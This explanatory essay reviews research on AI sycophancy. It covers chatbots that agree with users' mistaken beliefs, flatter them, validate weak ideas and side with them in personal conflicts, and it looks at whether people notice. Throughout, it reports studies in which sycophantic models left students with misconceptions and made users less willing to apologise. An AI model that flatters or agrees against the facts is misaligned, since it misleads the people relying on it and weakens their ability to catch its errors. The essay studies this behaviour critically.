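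A simpler measure of how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way), averaged 0.55 when that estimate was close to their own and 0.49 when it was far away. Confidence differed more, at 3.87 for close estimates and 3.24 for distant ones on a five-point scale. But the researchers left out all cases where the final estimate was within 5 points of the truth, so the comparison excludes anyone who caught the error and corrected it.

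Under time pressure, experts moved further towards the AI overall, but the link between the closeness of its estimate and the closeness of their final answer became slightly weaker. This suggests that lack of time to check is not the main reason people miss shared errors, since the link should then have become stronger. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

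In a 2024 study of AI-assisted decision-making, Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan asked mental health professionals and students to make a preliminary diagnosis from a written case, then showed them a mock AI recommendation. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the Difference?* that participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own diagnosis. Psychologists who considered themselves more expert were especially sceptical of advice that differed from theirs, according to Rosbach and colleagues. These results don't show that people miss more errors when the AI agrees with them, because someone who accepts matching advice may well be right.

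### Confirming or contradicting a self-diagnosis

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues ran their own experiment with 81 members of the public. Each participant read eight descriptions of symptoms. For each, they picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation, supposedly from an AI, before choosing again. The recommendation confirmed their first choice in half of the trials and contradicted it in the other half.

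| | AI confirms | AI contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 324 | 324 |
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Confidence before | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Confidence after | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Average time for final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The pattern was about the same whether the AI had a human-like or machine-like voice, even though participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy.

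The figures of 1.2 and 45.7 per cent are rates of changing a diagnosis, and they don't show how often people caught errors. The researchers weren't doctors and didn't decide which diagnoses were correct, so someone who kept a confirmed diagnosis might have been right to do so. Someone who always followed the AI would keep every confirmed diagnosis and change every contradicted one, even with no preference for agreement. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that deference alone could explain these figures.

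They rely more on confidence, which rose by almost a point after confirmation and barely fell after contradiction. In their view, an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence when contradicted as they gained when confirmed. But even an unbiased person can gain much more confidence from agreement than they lose from disagreement. Suppose such a person has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right diagnosis out of three, the AI has a 70 per cent chance, and each picks the two wrong ones equally often. If the AI independently agrees, the chance that the person is right rises to about 88 per cent. If it disagrees, its answer has a 54 per cent chance of being right and the person's has 35 per cent. An unbiased person would then switch to the AI's answer, and their confidence in their final choice would fall only from 60 to 54 per cent.

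This explanation fits less well for the people who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it. Their confidence should have dropped sharply, as in the example, but it fell by only 0.36 points on average. This could be confirmation bias, or they may have been the people who trusted the AI least.

Once the AI had confirmed their diagnosis, people decided in under three seconds, which suggests that they hardly considered an alternative. But no group chose again without a recommendation, and such a group might have been just as quick.

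### A chatbot that shares a novice's misconceptions

The experiments so far used a single piece of advice. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students a more open-ended problem. The students, who knew the basics of machine learning, worked with a chatbot to improve two programs that learn to sort data into categories. Each program had four planted faults, such as training data in which one category was ten times as common as the other.

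Before using a chatbot, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program and rated 12 statements about it from −100 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program. For one program, they used a sycophantic chatbot that supported their ideas, right or wrong. For the other, they used a version more likely to correct them. Afterwards, they rated the statements again.

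With the less sycophantic chatbot, students on average closed 49.3 per cent of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 4.8 per cent, which was not significantly above zero. Their wrong beliefs became significantly more accurate only with the less sycophantic version, although the total number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the two.

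One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a fault that the program didn't have. The chatbot agreed that the fault existed and wrote irrelevant code, and the student spent several more exchanges trying to make the code run. Students expressed misconceptions about equally often to both chatbots and relied on both to a similar extent, but they spent significantly more time following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic one. Most didn't notice the difference, and only 7 of the 24 described anything related to sycophancy when the researchers asked them to compare the chatbots.

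This is the closest of these experiments to ordinary chatbot use, and it shows that sycophantic agreement can leave people with misconceptions they would otherwise have corrected. But the sycophantic chatbot also gave worse advice. When another AI model compared the two versions' answers to questions that contained misconceptions, it judged the less sycophantic version more accurate 68 per cent of the time and the sycophantic one 23 per cent. Students may have done worse because they received fewer right answers, whether or not they checked agreeable answers less carefully.

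A third chatbot could separate these explanations if it were wrong as often as the sycophantic one, but about faults the students didn't already suspect. If students caught more of its errors than of the sycophantic one's, that would be much better evidence that agreement makes errors harder to spot.

Correct advice didn't always help either. Another student was sure that a program wasn't overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't apply to new data). The less sycophantic chatbot explained that it was, but the student ignored the suggested fix and later called the chatbot unreliable. The student had judged the explanation's plausibility against a misconception, and so rejected a true claim.

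### Following the AI against the evidence

People often give up a correct judgement because an AI disagrees, so an AI can mislead them even if it doesn't copy their mistakes. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians gave up their correct judgement in 44 per cent of the cases where only the AI was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists made their own judgement before seeing manipulated AI results. They changed it towards the AI's wrong answer in 61 of 180 cases. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with general practitioners, wrong advice about skin lesions reduced correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, and the doctors became slightly more confident.

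Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would trust an AI even when they could see evidence against it. The physicians saw 60 imaginary patients and decided, for each one, whether to give a new drug. They then saw whether the patient recovered. The AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well or equally badly in both groups.

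In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, patients had a 70 per cent chance of recovery with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the right answer was 50 for both groups. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, patients had a 70 per cent chance of recovery with or without the drug, so the right answer was 0.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Right rating |
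|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians believed the labels, which were wrong, and in the second experiment they also believed that a useless drug worked. Their choices made both mistakes harder to notice. In the first experiment, they gave the drug more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive", so about 19 of the 30 patients in that group would recover on average, compared with about 14 of 30 in the other. In the second, about 16 patients with that label would take the drug and recover, compared with about 8 in the other group. Physicians had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among patients who took the drug to see that the labels were wrong, and compare patients who took the drug with those who didn't to see that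 it was useless.

The argument about sycophantic AI starts with a belief the user already holds, but these physicians had no opinion about the patients until the AI supplied one. An AI can therefore mislead people without agreeing with them. But once the physicians accepted the labels, they treated the patients in ways that made the labels look right. Vinas and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to real clinics, where doctors know much more about their patients. They also didn't tell the physicians whether anyone had tested the AI, so many probably assumed it was reliable.

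These results narrow the difference between errors people share with the AI and errors they don't. Someone who always followed the AI's recommendations would miss both kinds equally. But most participants in these experiments didn't defer completely, and in the melanoma data, clinicians were still far more likely to end up right when they hadn't made the AI's mistake themselves.

### Harder to catch, or moved out of sight?

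Agreement could make a given error harder to catch. The driver might have thought of the alternator if the chatbot hadn't agreed with her about the battery. The evidence is suggestive at best. Physicians who thought aloud hardly questioned an AI that agreed with them. People also became more confident after agreement and chose again within seconds, and confidence may also build up over a longer conversation. But none of these studies compared the same mistake with and without the AI's agreement.

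Even if agreement has no such effect, a sycophantic AI can still cause people to miss more of its errors, because it repeats their mistakes. Suppose that a user and an AI, like the woman and the independent mechanic in the earlier example, each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong, with about 4 errors in common. If the user catches 5 per cent of the shared errors and 60 per cent of the AI's other errors, she misses about 4 of the shared errors and 6 of the others, or about 10 in total.

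If the AI instead always agrees with her, all 20 of its errors match her own mistakes, so she misses 19 of them. That is nearly twice as many as she misses with the other AI, even though both have the same average accuracy.

These catch rates are assumptions, but the melanoma data give a similar result. With the rates from that experiment, missed errors would rise from about 10 to about 17. The rise could be smaller in practice, because the clinicians and the AI tended to make the same mistakes on difficult lesions. A sycophantic AI would also repeat the user's careless mistakes, which people are more likely to notice when they look again. If the user caught only 5 per cent of each kind of error, she would miss 19 with either system.

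The ethicists Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed that a doctor using AI as a second opinion should consult another human when the AI's diagnosis differs substantially from their own, but needn't do anything more when it agrees. In *AI and XAI second opinion*, Rosenbacke and three co-authors object that such a rule would overlook false confirmations, in which the AI agrees with a doctor's mistake. In the melanoma data, consulting a colleague after every disagreement would have meant a second look at 359 of the clinicians' 509 initial mistakes, but not at the 150 they shared with the AI. If the AI always agreed, doctors following the rule would never consult a colleague.

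## Does flattery lower scrutiny, and do users notice it?

A driver who can't see anything wrong with a chatbot's answer about her battery might still have reason to doubt the chatbot. If she knew that it agreed with nearly everyone, she could treat its agreement as very weak evidence and get a second opinion. Source vigilance would then make up for a failure of content vigilance. But first she has to realise that the chatbot tends to agree with her, and people are often slow to suspect those who please them.

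### Advice and the adviser's motives

Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, worked out how far a sensible listener should trust an adviser who may have something to gain. In their model, the adviser cares partly about what the listener will get from following the advice and partly about what he will get himself:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × adviser's reward.

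The weight λ measures the adviser's benevolence, from 0 (entirely selfish) to 1 (entirely altruistic). The higher the joint reward from a piece of advice, the more likely he is to give it. The listener infers whether the advice is good for her by comparing how likely he would be to give it if it were good with how likely he would be to give it if it were bad.

Suppose a customer is choosing between two credit cards. One is worth 1 to her and the other is worth nothing, but she has no idea which is which. An adviser recommends the first card, and he may get a bonus, worth 1 to him, if she takes it. In this simplified version of the model, he recommends the first card with probability σ(4*D*), where *D* is the first card's joint reward minus the second's. The table shows how likely the first card is to be the better one for her, given that he recommended it.

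| Adviser | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly selfish (λ = 0.2) | 69% | 52% |
| Mostly benevolent (λ = 0.8) | 96% | 92% |

A bonus makes the selfish adviser's recommendation almost useless to her, because he would probably have recommended the card even if it was bad for her. It makes the benevolent adviser's recommendation only slightly less useful.

The same calculation applies to an adviser who gains by agreeing with her. If she thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, agreement from a selfish adviser who wants to please her should raise her estimate only to 52 per cent. His disagreement should count for more than usual, raising her estimate that the claim is false to 82 per cent, compared with 69 per cent if he had nothing to gain by agreeing.

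Oktar and colleagues tested the model on 626 people in the United States, who imagined getting advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to earn a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less if they thought the adviser cared about them. Average ratings closely matched the model's predictions, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. However, a cruder rule that subtracts the adviser's incentive from their benevolence fitted individual answers slightly better.

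In a second experiment, with 555 other people, the adviser and the listener gained together, for example by splitting the bonus. Larger bonuses now made people trust the advice more. The model predicted this, while the crude rule predicted the opposite. The researchers had excluded 83 people who didn't understand that the rewards went together, so the results cover only people who understood this.

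People can evidently reason quite well about motives that are explained to them. These participants knew the size of every bonus, but chatbot users have to work out for themselves that anything inclines the chatbot to agree.

### Why flattery works on its target

Psychologists use "ingratiation" to mean trying to get someone to like you, for example by flattering them, doing them favours or agreeing with their opinions. In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) combined the results of earlier research. He found that ingratiation slightly improved ratings of the ingratiator's performance and had a larger effect on how much people liked the ingratiator. The effects varied with how obvious the ingratiation seemed and whether the person judging was its target or an observer.

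Roos Vonk's 2002 work helps explain the difference between targets and observers. As Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) describe it in *Too Naïve to Lead*, people enjoy hearing good things about themselves and want to believe them. Flattery also matches the favourable view most people already have of themselves, so they often don't examine the flatterer's motives. Observers don't get this pleasure and are more likely to think the compliment is self-interested.

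Judging a compliment resembles checking whether any other claim is plausible. A compliment is a claim about the listener, and she accepts it easily if she already believes something similar. She then has little reason to wonder why the speaker made it.

Observers may become suspicious without trying to. Ham and Vonk (2011) argue in *Impressions of impression management* that someone who reads that John volunteered to help paint his boss's house may spontaneously infer that he is ingratiating himself.

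In Rogers and colleagues' studies of 4,612 participants, observers tended to think that leaders who did favours for flatterers were naive. But observers aren't always better judges. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that people who see someone else receive a compliment spontaneously compare themselves with that person, which can affect their reaction even when the compliment seems sincere. Conversations with chatbots also usually have no observer.

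Recognising flattery doesn't remove its effect. In experiments published in 2010, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed people a leaflet in which a department store praised their sense of fashion. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, readers overwhelmingly recognised this as flattery meant to sell clothes. But the researchers' university reports that those who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the store much more favourably than those who could take their time (HKUST, 2010).

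In another experiment, people chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54 per cent took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80 per cent of those who chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta argue that people consciously correct for flattery, but that the correction comes to mind less easily as time passes, while the good feeling remains. Flattery had less effect on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities, and more on those who had written about something they wanted to change.

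Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or generic feedback. Those who received insincere praise knew that it had nothing to do with how well they had done. They still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than those who received generic feedback did. They responded much like those who received sincere praise. The groups were small, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

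This is good evidence that flattery makes people like its source, but much weaker evidence that flattery lowers scrutiny, because someone can like a shop or a computer and still notice its factual errors. To test the effect on scrutiny, an experimenter would have to give flattered and unflattered people the same true and false statements and count the errors each group caught.

### Warmth without a motive

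People usually start to suspect a flatterer when they see a motive. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) defines sycophancy between people by two features, slavishness and an instrumental aim. A chatbot has no promotion or sales commission to gain, so users may have less reason to suspect its flattery.

Maynard suggests that this is part of the problem. He describes a chatbot's fluency, warmth and apparent disinterest as "honest non-signals", meaning that the traits are real but don't mean what they would in a person. Someone who talks fluently about alternators has usually learned about them, whereas a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. A friend who spends an evening helping with the car gives up her time, which is some evidence that she cares, but a chatbot gives up nothing by being patient. A person with nothing to gain by agreeing probably agrees because he thinks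 you are right, while a chatbot with no interests of its own may agree because of how its developer trained it.

Advertisers' boasts also take little effort to produce, but people know this and know what the advertiser wants, so they discount the boasts. Maynard thinks people don't discount chatbots' answers in the same way because the answers look as though they took effort, address the user's particular question and come from something with no visible stake in the outcome.

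In the credit card example, a user who thinks the chatbot has nothing to gain would use the "no bonus" column. But if training has rewarded agreement, the chatbot's answers will be biased towards her view, much as a bonus would bias a person's advice, so she should use the other column. She could reason soundly about the chatbot's motives and still trust it too much.

Maynard proposes testing his hypothesis by checking whether people detect sycophantic agreement less often from an AI than from a person, and whether the AI's agreement changes their beliefs more. He expects weaker effects among users who have been warned, know the subject well, compare several sources or get clear feedback about the AI's mistakes. He also notes that people learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century and may learn to distrust chatbots' agreement in the same way.

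Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more exposed than others. They use AI more, may be overconfident that they would spot a problem, and often work with it so closely that its suggestions start to feel like their own thoughts. They may also be better at finding reasons for whatever they have come to believe. He cites research by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who were better with numbers were more politically polarised, because they used their skills selectively.

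But Maynard acknowledges that heavy users also see more of an AI's mistakes and could become better judges of it. In the melanoma experiment, skill gave no obvious protection once a clinician and the AI had made the same mistake, but the best clinicians made fewer mistakes to begin with. The numbers were also very small.

### Noticing praise, a habit or an error

Suppose a chatbot congratulates the driver on a sharp diagnosis and agrees that her battery has worn out. She may notice that the praise is excessive and still trust the diagnosis. After a few more conversations, she may notice that the chatbot agrees with whatever cause she suggests, and stop treating its agreement as evidence. Or she may remember the flickering warning light and realise that this diagnosis is wrong, without doubting the chatbot in general.

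Noticing that a chatbot tends to agree with them doesn't show users what they got wrong. By discounting the chatbot's agreement, the driver avoids becoming overconfident, but she still wrongly blames the battery.

People can also fail to notice sycophancy. Most of the novices in Bo and colleagues' programming experiment described nothing like it, even after using two versions of the chatbot. Participants in the *Science* study of personal conflicts rated sycophantic and other answers as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026).

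### What Reddit users look for

Some users notice when an AI flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users recognised sycophancy by stock praise at the start of an answer, such as "Perfect" or "Excellent". One said they had learned to skip the compliments and look for where the content began.

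Other users tested whether chatbots tended to agree with them. One who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed weak ideas and found that it supported those too. Some put the same question to another chatbot, or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. Another user advised asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, rather than saying you felt ill after eating one and asking whether they are an allergen.

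Proposing a bad idea on purpose to test a chatbot works only if you know the idea is bad. The driver can't run this test on her own diagnosis, because she thinks it is right. She could test the chatbot on a subject she knows better to see whether it agrees with a bad idea, but she would have to suspect the chatbot first. ChatGPT's encouragement had convinced one Reddit user that a project would succeed. The user lost that confidence after people began to say the chatbot was designed to please, and then gave up the project.

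These posts can't show what share of sycophantic answers users detect, because they give neither the number users received nor the number they recognised. Fifty complaints could come from a group of 100 people who received sycophantic answers or from a group of 100,000. Noshin and colleagues also found the posts by searching for 73 terms, including "flattery" and "sycophantic", and people who never notice sycophancy have little reason to write about it.

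Some complaints may also be mistaken, since a chatbot that praises a good idea isn't necessarily being sycophantic, and one that contradicts itself may just be unreliable. Reddit users are younger, more Western and more familiar with technology than most people. The researchers estimated that about 9.5 per cent of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 10 per cent expressed positive ones. But they got these figures by matching lists of words, and their search terms included some as ordinary as "letter" and "conversation".

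### When sycophancy lowers trust

In an experiment, unlike on Reddit, the researcher knows which users received sycophantic answers. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants answered each question themselves before they could consult a chatbot. Half were given standard ChatGPT, and half were given a version instructed to agree enthusiastically with everything they said, regardless of the facts. All participants had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

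Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. The sycophantic group also reported less trust in language models afterwards. Even some of the 29 may not have trusted the chatbot, because if a chatbot always endorses your first answer, you can follow its advice just by sticking to that answer.

Carro told half of each group the right answers as they went along, to see whether people disliked the sycophancy itself or only the mistakes it led to. Among those who used the sycophantic version and didn't learn the answers, reported trust didn't change significantly. But 16 of them had followed the chatbot throughout, and 15 of those said its answers were not reliable or accurate. Twelve explicitly blamed its tendency to agree with them. So people can notice that a chatbot tends to agree with them without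 knowing which of its answers are wrong, and they may still give the answer it endorsed.

The chatbot's sycophancy was unusually easy to notice in Carro's study. She acknowledges that its agreement was highly exaggerated, and many participants attributed it to the customised version or to the prompt they had to enter. She also excluded 70 people, 41 per cent of participants, because they hadn't followed the instructions or because the sycophantic version had malfunctioned and given accurate answers.

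Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. The chatbot either adapted to the user's opinion or kept giving both sides, and its tone was either full of praise or neutral. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Adapted to the user's opinion | Gave both sides |
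|---|---|---|
| Full of praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the chatbot seem less authentic to them when it also praised them, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. The researchers statistically linked these differences to differences in trust. The effect was small, and the neutral versions were also more formal, so praise may not be the only cause. But praise also made the chatbot seem more like a social being, which went with greater trust.

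One of Sun and Wang's measures comes close to scrutiny. It combined irritation with negative thoughts, including looking for flaws in how the chatbot presented information. Participants scored lower when the chatbot adapted to their opinion (2.09) than when it gave both sides (2.75), while praise made no significant difference. This suggests that agreement reduces fault-finding more than flattery does. But the measure mixes fault-finding with irritation, and the conversations were about opinions, so it can't show whether anyone missed an error.

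Participants were also not very good at recognising what the chatbot was doing. Those whose chatbot adapted to them rated it 4.58 out of 7 for adjusting to their views, but those whose chatbot was instructed to stay balanced rated it 4.01. Ratings of how complimentary it was differed even less, at 4.97 for the praising versions and 4.81 for the neutral ones. Each person had only one conversation and nothing to compare it with.

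One participant whose chatbot both praised and agreed compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Another, whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone, noticed the agreement but thought he was simply making good points, not that the chatbot was programmed to agree. Vennemeyer and colleagues' work suggests that it is technically possible to reduce a chatbot's praise without reducing its agreement. A developer who did this could therefore make the chatbot's sycophancy harder to notice.

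## If the AI only repeats what users believe, what harm does it do?

A driver who thinks her battery has worn out may not notice when a chatbot wrongly agrees. But she was going to buy a battery anyway, so the chatbot may not have harmed her. If people mainly miss errors that match what they already believe, the errors they miss may be the ones that matter least.

### Mercier's objection

Hugo Mercier makes this argument about propaganda and false news. When people accept a message because it fits what they believe, it can't change their beliefs much, and they tend to reject the messages that would. In his example, the story that vaccines cause autism only justified a distrust that parents already felt. A reply to a reader's comment at Persuasion, an online magazine, applies the same reasoning to the reports in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Much of the public already thought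 Saddam Hussein would want such weapons, and many people were probably glad of a reason for war. So they accepted the reports easily, but the reports "likely didn't have much influence".

In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier also argues that some beliefs have little effect on what people do. He calls these reflective beliefs, and people can hold them just as firmly as the intuitive beliefs they act on. If his wife tells him she'll be at home tonight, his belief is intuitive, and he acts as though he had seen her there. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents will probably be frightened and keep quiet, or contact a journalist anonymously. But most people who believe in a conspiracy they have only read about don't behave as if they were in danger.

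But people can act on many of the beliefs they bring to chatbots. The driver will spend money because of what she believes about her battery, and someone who thinks it was fine to read his sister's messages won't apologise to her.

Mercier's main point is harder to answer, but it doesn't rule out harm. The chatbot might leave the driver's opinion unchanged but make her so sure of it that she stops checking. Its agreement may also have deprived her of a correction, because a more accurate chatbot would have told her about the alternator.

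### What three agreements are worth

Agreement is evidence that someone is right only if the source would have been less likely to agree had they been wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × P(agrees if she is right) / P(agrees if she is wrong).

Suppose the driver is 60 per cent sure about the battery, or odds of 1.5 to 1. She assumes that the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong. She asks it three times in different words, it agrees each time, and she treats each answer as independent evidence. Her odds become 1.5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 40.5 to 1, which makes her about 98 per cent sure.

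The chatbot agrees with 95 per cent of users who are right and 90 per cent of users who are wrong, so each time it agrees with a user, she should multiply her odds of being right by only 1.06.

| Agreements | Her confidence | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 82% | 61% |
| 2 | 93% | 63% |
| 3 | 98% | 64% |

Even 64 per cent is a generous estimate. If the chatbot would have repeated its first answer however she phrased the question, the second and third agreements give her no new evidence, and she should stay at 61 per cent.

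Her greater confidence might change what she does, even though her opinion is the same. Suppose a new battery costs £120 and a garage will test the old one for £20. If she is 60 per cent confident that she needs a new battery, buying one without a test would waste £48 on average, so the test is worth paying for. At 98 per cent, she expects to waste only about £3, so she skips the test. At the justified 64 per cent, the expected waste is £43, and she should still have the test.

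If she had started out 95 per cent sure, she would have skipped the test anyway. Mercier's objection is therefore stronger for people who have already made up their minds than for people who have a hunch and want to check it.

### A guessing game with a chatbot

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tested whether people gain confidence this way in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. Participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. A chatbot then showed them another three numbers that fitted the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even.

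Many people assume the numbers have to go up by 2. The chatbot gave one group examples that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12, and another group examples that contradicted it, such as 2-8-14. A third group saw even numbers from a random list, whatever they had guessed. A fourth used GPT-5.1 with no instructions about how to choose examples.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
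|---|---|---|
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to validate people enthusiastically but didn't tell it how to choose examples, and 11.8 per cent of the group found the rule.

Batista and Griffiths explain the result without assuming that anyone is lazy or biased. Imagine that the numbers run from 2 to 20 and a participant can't decide between "even numbers going up by 2" and "any even numbers". The narrow rule fits 8 sequences, and the broad one fits 1,000. If she thinks the chatbot picks examples at random, 8-10-12 is 125 times as likely under the narrow rule, so she should become more than 99 per cent sure of it. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because she had guessed the narrow rule, the example is not evidence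 for that rule over the broad one.

Suppose there are many such participants, half of whom guess the narrow rule and half the broad one, and the chatbot gives each of them examples typical of their own guess. Afterwards, about half still believe each rule, so the group is no closer to the truth, but nearly everyone is now certain. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that when the data come from the user's own hypothesis, the average belief across users stays the same while each user grows more confident.

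The experiment fits this account only in part. Confidence rose by just 5 points with the ordinary chatbot, and the large difference between groups arose because random examples made people much less confident. The chatbot seems to have done more harm by not giving people surprising examples than by making them overconfident. Every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.1 made people worse at the puzzle than they would have been alone. People shown random examples were more likely to leave before giving a final rating (16 per cent, against 2 per cent of those shown examples that fitted their guess), which may have distorted the confidence figures. The gap between examples that fitted people's guesses and examples that contradicted them, 8.4 against 14.1 per cent, could be due to chance.

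Every example the chatbot gave was true, but it supplied new evidence and selected it to suit users. This kind of sycophancy therefore does more than repeat what users believe.

### Who should apologise?

Myra Cheng and five co-authors studied a more personal kind of belief in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with people who give advice, and found that the models' rate of affirming users' actions was 49 percentage points higher. The paper and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* both give this difference as 49 per cent rather than 49 points. An earlier version of the paper gives the counts for about 3,000 requests for advice. Among answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do, 39 per cent of the human answers approved, compared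 with an average of 87 per cent for the models, a difference of 48 points and more than twice the human rate.

Most answers did neither. Counting all of them gives a different picture.

| Answers from | Approved | Disapproved | No explicit position |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| The 11 models together | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models approved about twice as often as people did, but the bigger difference is that they hardly ever disapproved. The human answers came from advice columnists and popular Reddit replies, which may be blunter than a friend would be. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong.

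The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they were the person in one of four such Reddit posts. In one post, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at the home of his brother, whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants read an answer that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group's ratings were on seven-point scales.

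| Experiment | People | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, labelled as AI or human advice | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those given the sycophantic AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest.

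Neither a warm tone nor the adviser's label changed these effects, although people trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. After the live conversations, 7 per cent of those who had used the sycophantic chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8 per cent for the other chatbot.

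But the other chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap between the groups could therefore mean that agreement made people more self-righteous, that disapproval made them more contrite, or both. A neutral chatbot would have helped to separate these effects, but the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. They also chose real conflicts in which either side might have a point, so nobody knows how many participants should have apologised. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit readers had judged the person to be wrong, but the participants had no stake in the conflict and no long-held belief for the AI to confirm.

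The live conversations suggest how agreement could cause harm even when the user's opinion stays the same. The sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of its messages, much less often than the disapproving chatbot did. As in the number puzzle, users missed information that might have made them think again.

### Political opinions and everyday choices

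In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conversations with a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but saw the challenging one as highly biased.

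This result shows that a message can strengthen a belief it already fits. The effect came mainly from one-sided facts, so the chatbots were again doing more than repeating people's opinions. But they had been instructed to agree, and Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje and colleagues found no effect for standard models.

The best evidence against serious harm comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks that economists often study, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving the stranger little or a lot. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or neither, and made their choice. If agreement pushes people further the way they already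 lean, those who leaned in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to a chatbot.

Conversations with the ordinary chatbot brought people closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Taken individually, 10 of the 30 tasks showed a significant effect in this direction and only one showed the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people apart.

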